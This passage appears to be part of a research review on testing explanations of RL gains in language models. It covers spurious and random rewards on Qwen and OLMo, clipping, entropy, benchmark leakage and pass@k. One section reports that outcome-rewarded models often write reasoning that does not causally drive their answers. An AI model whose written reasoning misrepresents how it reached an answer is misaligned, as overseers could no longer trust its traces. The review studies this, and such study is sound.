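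How well a trained agent copes with altered states doesn't necessarily predict how well it will learn a new task. Witty and colleagues trained some of their Amidar agents with up to 50 random moves at the start of each episode. The agent trained with 50 earned almost twice as much reward in altered states as one trained without them. They then changed how the enemies moved, kept the early layers of each network fixed and retrained the rest for 25 million steps. The agents that had done better in altered states had no consistent advantage. The retraining tested whether an agent's learned features could be reused, which isn't quite the same as testing how well the algorithm learns from scratch.

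Researchers usually predict how an algorithm will do somewhere new from its benchmark rank, but there is little direct evidence on how accurate those predictions are. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that appears in several benchmark suites. The choice of version drastically changed how well algorithms seemed to perform. If results on one Hopper don't carry over to another, they are unlikely to reliably predict results on a different robot. Similarly, the exploration bonuses that did well on Montezuma's Revenge did not do well on other hard games. Both examples show that rank can fail as a predictor, but they don't show how often it fails.

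They also do not show that predictions from mechanisms would be better. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of prediction directly, though the design would be simple. For each of a set of new environments, researchers would write down which of two algorithms should win according to benchmark rank and which according to the claimed mechanism, and then train both algorithms. Suppose that in 20 environments the mechanism-based prediction is right 17 times and the rank-based prediction 12 times, and that the two differ in nine. The mechanism-based prediction would be right in seven of those nine, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.18). A convincing comparison would need more environments, or ones chosen because the two predictions differ.

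## Testing explanations of reinforcement learning in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers who train such a model by RL treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the model as the policy. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks each finished answer and assigns the reward. The usual evidence that this training works is a higher score on mathematics or programming tests, which many researchers interpret as better reasoning. That interpretation is a claim about mechanism, and a 2025 experiment with random rewards gave good reason to doubt it.

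### From checked answers to a changed model

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the algorithm is GRPO. The model writes eight answers, and a program compares each with the correct answer, 408. GRPO then scores each answer relative to the group. If three are correct, each of those scores about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. The update makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. A bad step in an answer that happens to end in the correct result, 408, therefore becomes more likely too.

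Training usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and GRPO limits them with the same clipping as PPO. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping takes effect, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping may therefore favour tokens the model already tends to write.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the gains after 300 training steps:

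| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer that put something in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward also worked with other probabilities, from 0.1% to 70%. With a probability of zero, all the scores were zero and the model didn't change, as expected.

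The results differed in other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that train with very little supervision. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others. Researchers who tested such a method only on Qwen would have attributed to its reward a gain that random rewards could nearly match.

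The fact that most rewarded answers are correct does not explain why random rewards help, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If six of eight answers are correct, random rewards favour about three of them and penalise about three, so on average they push the model neither towards correct answers nor away from them.

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the gain, and each makes a different prediction:

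| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training brings out a useful habit from pretraining | Inducing the habit in another way gives a similar gain, and blocking it removes the gain |
| Test questions leaked into the pretraining data | The gain disappears on comparable new questions |
| Clipping favours what the model already does | The gain disappears when clipping is off |
| Training lowers policy entropy | The gain appears when entropy falls and not when it rises |
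| A poor prompt made the starting score too low | The gain shrinks when the untrained model gets a better prompt |

Several of these could be true together. Clipping might supply the push, for example, and a pretraining habit might be what it strengthens.

### A habit of writing code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its answers and then predicts what the code would output, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

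If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for 10 of the 21.4 points gained. This estimate is rough because the questions the model first answered without code may be harder or easier than the rest. It suggests that the shift explains part of the gain but leaves much of it unexplained.

Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly, without any training, by forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15.0 points. The score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which had done worse with code than without it, fell by 19.4 points, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 21.6. This is good evidence that writing code improves the specialised model's answers, and it shows why the same habit would not help other models.

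To block Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code, Shao and colleagues withheld the spurious rewards from any answer containing the word "python". The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping the model, as predicted, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, though its gains on harder tests shrank. Something other than code must therefore contribute, and they suggest that less repetitive writing may be part of it.

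The low starting score could account for some of the rest. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text can raise its score before training, although they report that their main findings hold across prompts. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official or standardised figures and found discrepancies. They argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should show that the trained model at least beats the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

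### Clipping and entropy

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping causes the gains from random rewards, but they left the exact mechanism open. The abstract of their February 2026 revision is firmer and presents clipping bias as the explanation.

They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, and in two other set-ups changed the batch sizes so that the program made only one update per batch, which clipping can't affect. None of the three gave a robust improvement over 650 steps, and the increase in code disappeared as well. But repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved a great deal.

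In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same main settings on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. Clipping evidently isn't necessary for a model to improve, though it helps keep training stable.

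Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to matter. This argument is weaker than the evidence from their runs, because with random rewards the ordinary part points in random directions and mostly cancels out, whereas a bias accumulates. Over $n$ independent answers, noise of size 17 grows to about $17\sqrt{n}$ and a steady bias of size 1 grows to $n$. The bias is larger once $n$ passes 289, and a single batch of 128 questions with 16 answers each has 2,048 answers. But the true ratio may be far above 17, and only part of the correction may push in a consistent direction, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the correction matters.

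Their measurements of policy entropy are more useful. Entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it, and scores could improve in both cases. In training on harder problems, they found a case where lower entropy led to a worse policy. Falling entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Because entropy falls in most ordinary training, an experimenter without the runs in which it rose could easily have concluded that falling entropy caused the gains.

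Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $c$ of $G$ answers are correct, they define the damage as the push towards correct answers that random rewards fail to give, compared with accurate rewards. Its average is

$$\text{damage} = \frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are correct. But it is also 3 when only 4 are correct, so less damage doesn't always mean a stronger model. More importantly, the damage given by the formula equals the whole push that accurate rewards would have supplied. Random rewards leave an average push of zero, however strong the model is. The formula can therefore explain why training disturbs strong models less, but not why they improve.

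### Leaked test questions

MATH-500 is an old public benchmark, so its questions and answers could have been in a model's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.80%. This is strong evidence that the questions were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the gain from random rewards.

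*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested that step with newly generated calculation problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random or wrong ones, and collapsed quickly with inverted ones. The leakage explanation predicts this result, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in form and in the skills they require. A habit that helps with competition problems might therefore be useless here even if nothing had leaked.

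The results on AIME 2025, a hard competition held after the models' training data ended, have a similar problem. Shao and colleagues found changes of between −0.4 and 4.5 points with rewards other than correct ones, and a clear advantage for correct rewards. The questions were new, but they were also harder, which might by itself make the gains smaller. Testing the models on new questions that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty would separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. One observation counts against simple recall of answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on familiar questions with changed numbers, for which memorised answers would be wrong.

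In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve stored answers, and that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval while later layers adapt to it. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo models got worse at predicting both.

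Their main causal test restored the original weights in part of the trained model. They applied it to questions that they treated as leaked because the model had got them wrong before training and right afterwards:

| Layers with restored weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| 21–22 | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 did more harm, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that these layers are more important, but it also changed three layers instead of two. On MATH-500 the loss per layer was 4 points in one case and 3 in the other, and on MinervaMath it was 5.3 and 5. Restoring groups of three layers elsewhere in the network would be a better comparison.

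The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Some questions that changed from wrong to right did so by luck or because the model learned the answer format. Selecting these questions also pushed the score close to 100%, so almost any disturbance would lower it. The paper also reports that the original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions, which is hard to reconcile with choosing them because that model got them wrong. Either the two evaluations differed or the model did not consistently repeat many of its original mistakes. Choosing questions only by evidence of leakage, such as successful reconstruction, would give a fairer sample.

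Yan and colleagues ran a useful control on LiveMathBench, a benchmark they consider free of leaks. Accuracy on the selected questions stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored. They also built a detector that weakens some of the suspected units only when a prompt looks leaked. It acted on none of 100 LiveMathBench questions and on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right. The model then got 19 of those 128 questions wrong, which suggests that the units contribute to some answers. The other 85% stayed correct, perhaps because the intervention was mild or because most of the new correct answers had another cause.

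Chen and colleagues reject leakage as the general explanation, partly because their Llama model also improved. But they also report that both the model it was built on and the model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not achieve similar gains, though this shows only that leakage isn't sufficient to produce them. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

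### The same answers for two different models

The strongest test so far is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B (copies of the model saved during training) on newly generated arithmetic word problems. It compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused data.

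In their main experiment, each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the experimenters assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 paired runs for each combination. The design is almost the same as group A's test with recorded episodes. Because both checkpoints received the same answers and rewards, any difference in the results must come from the checkpoints.

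| Source of the answers | Average gain, pretraining checkpoint | Average gain, mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. The source of the answers mattered too, so part of Chen and colleagues' account could still be right. Recall of leaked answers can't explain the gains, because the problems were new. Mid-training could still have taught the model to solve problems of this kind.

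Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens and gave random rewards, using 32 seeds per condition. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The instruction seems to make the model produce mathematical writing, which the random updates can strengthen.

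Individual runs differed widely from these averages. The mid-training checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs when it generated its own answers during training, but nearly all of the gain came from four runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Shao and colleagues' finding that OLMo doesn't benefit from random rewards may therefore depend on the checkpoint they used as well as the test.

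A positive average can also arise without any push towards better answers. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain up to 86.5. If random updates change its behaviour, and it already has the skill to do much better, a few runs with large gains will outweigh many with small losses. This explanation would fit the average push of zero and the large spread. If it is correct, the same training should hurt a model that already uses its skill well. An experimenter could test this by using random rewards to further train a model that has already improved with correct ones.

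### New abilities or better use of old ones

Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any gain from such rewards must therefore come from abilities the model already had or from information in its prompts. Researchers disagree about whether correct rewards add new abilities.

A single attempt can't settle this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

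$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of 72%.

Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%. Training made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can ever solve.

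Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL sharpens existing abilities and adds no fundamentally new ones.

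A common objection is that pass@k may overstate the untrained model's ability, because with many attempts it can guess the right number through bad reasoning. RL may then deserve credit for replacing guesses with sound solutions. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results also count against the objection, since a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. But the samples of hard competition problems were small, with the untrained model producing sound solutions to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six.

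They also tested whether lower entropy explained the narrowing. When they made the trained model's output random enough to match the untrained model's entropy, it did slightly better but still fell short of the untrained model. Lower entropy therefore accounts for at most part of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because adding randomness at every token doesn't restore the particular alternatives that training removed.

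The comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, is a valuable control. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every $k$, so the measure can detect a wider range of solvable problems. This makes the failure to find a wider range after RL more informative.

The conclusion still depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@256 is only 2.5%. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would look like a new ability at $k = 256$ and like sharpening at $k = 100,000$. A testable claim has to fix $k$ in advance. Yue and colleagues studied particular models and fairly short training, so they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the untrained one.

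The OLMo results show why the single-attempt score is a poor guide to whether reinforcement learning adds a new ability. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score on arithmetic problems by 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. Even the larger gain may not reflect a new ability. If the model started with a 2.5% chance of solving each problem, its pass@128 would already have been 96%. The gain would be much better evidence of a new ability if the model had always solved a few problems and never solved the others. Mao and colleagues suggest measuring pass@k as a next step for random rewards, and it would be just as informative for correct ones.

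### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

A model trained in this way usually writes out its reasoning before giving an answer, but the reward depends only on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short to test whether it led to the answer.

They stop the reasoning after each token $k$, force the model to answer, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare this with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

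$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. The divergence between the two corresponding distributions is 0.37 with natural logarithms, so the CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, the CIR is 0, and the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason.

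The second measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The experimenters delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can pass it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and they tended to fall on tasks with smaller gains.

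In advanced geometry, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, and both measures rose. In matrix manipulation, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan, so a higher score did not always mean better reasoning.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the tasks without written reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct training did about as well as training with written reasoning, or better. This control doesn't rely on cutting off the text, and it shows that written reasoning added little to what the model learned on those tasks.

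The interpretation is less certain when CIR is high, because cutting the text removes both its content and the extra computation the model performs while writing more tokens. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length would separate these effects. The 50-point threshold also needs testing on new tasks, since Yu and colleagues present it as a pattern in their results, not a prediction.

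They report two remedies that raised both measures. One was training on a small set of good worked solutions before RL. The other was adding the measures themselves to the reward, which left accuracy about the same. A high CIR after training on CIR mainly shows that the training worked, much as high entropy does in an agent rewarded for entropy. The replacement test would be a more independent check.

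### Few runs, unknown data and too many states

The basic methods from small environments carry over well to language models. An experimenter can induce a habit through the prompt, replay the same answers to two learners, or restore part of a network. Repeating the experiment is much harder. Of Mao and colleagues' eight runs, four made large gains and the other four gained little or nothing on average. If each run has an even chance of success, a team that runs three seeds has a one-in-eight chance of seeing only successes and the same chance of seeing none. Chance alone could therefore produce disagreements like the one over clipping.

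The eight results imply a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. Detecting a change that halves the 26.8-point gain would take about 80 runs per arm by Lehr's rule. Branching a single run takes less compute, but all the branches share the same earlier training. The test set also adds noise. Verma describes a comparison in which the ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 questions to 500.

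Leakage is hard to rule out when a model's training data are undisclosed. If a model can complete a question from its beginning, that can reveal that it has seen the question, but failing to complete it doesn't prove that it hasn't. A controlled experiment would put half of a new set of questions in a small model's pretraining data and keep the other half out. If leakage explains the gains from random rewards, training with those rewards should help far more on the half that was included. Open models such as OLMo make this kind of work more practical, because outsiders can inspect the data and start from earlier checkpoints.

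Experimenters can't measure a language model's exploration by counting visits to each state, as they can in a gridworld, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Policy entropy is easy to estimate, but it treats two wordings of the same solution as different behaviour, much as a count bonus treats each picture on a noisy screen as a new state.

Grouping answers by method avoids this problem. With answers split into those that use Python and those that don't, the entropy over the two groups fell from about 0.65 to 0.18 nats when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards. This entropy measures the change that the habit explanation predicts, whereas token-level entropy could rise or fall with the wording. The experimenter has to choose the groups before seeing the results, and a split by the word "python" will miss useful habits that nobody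 thought to look for.
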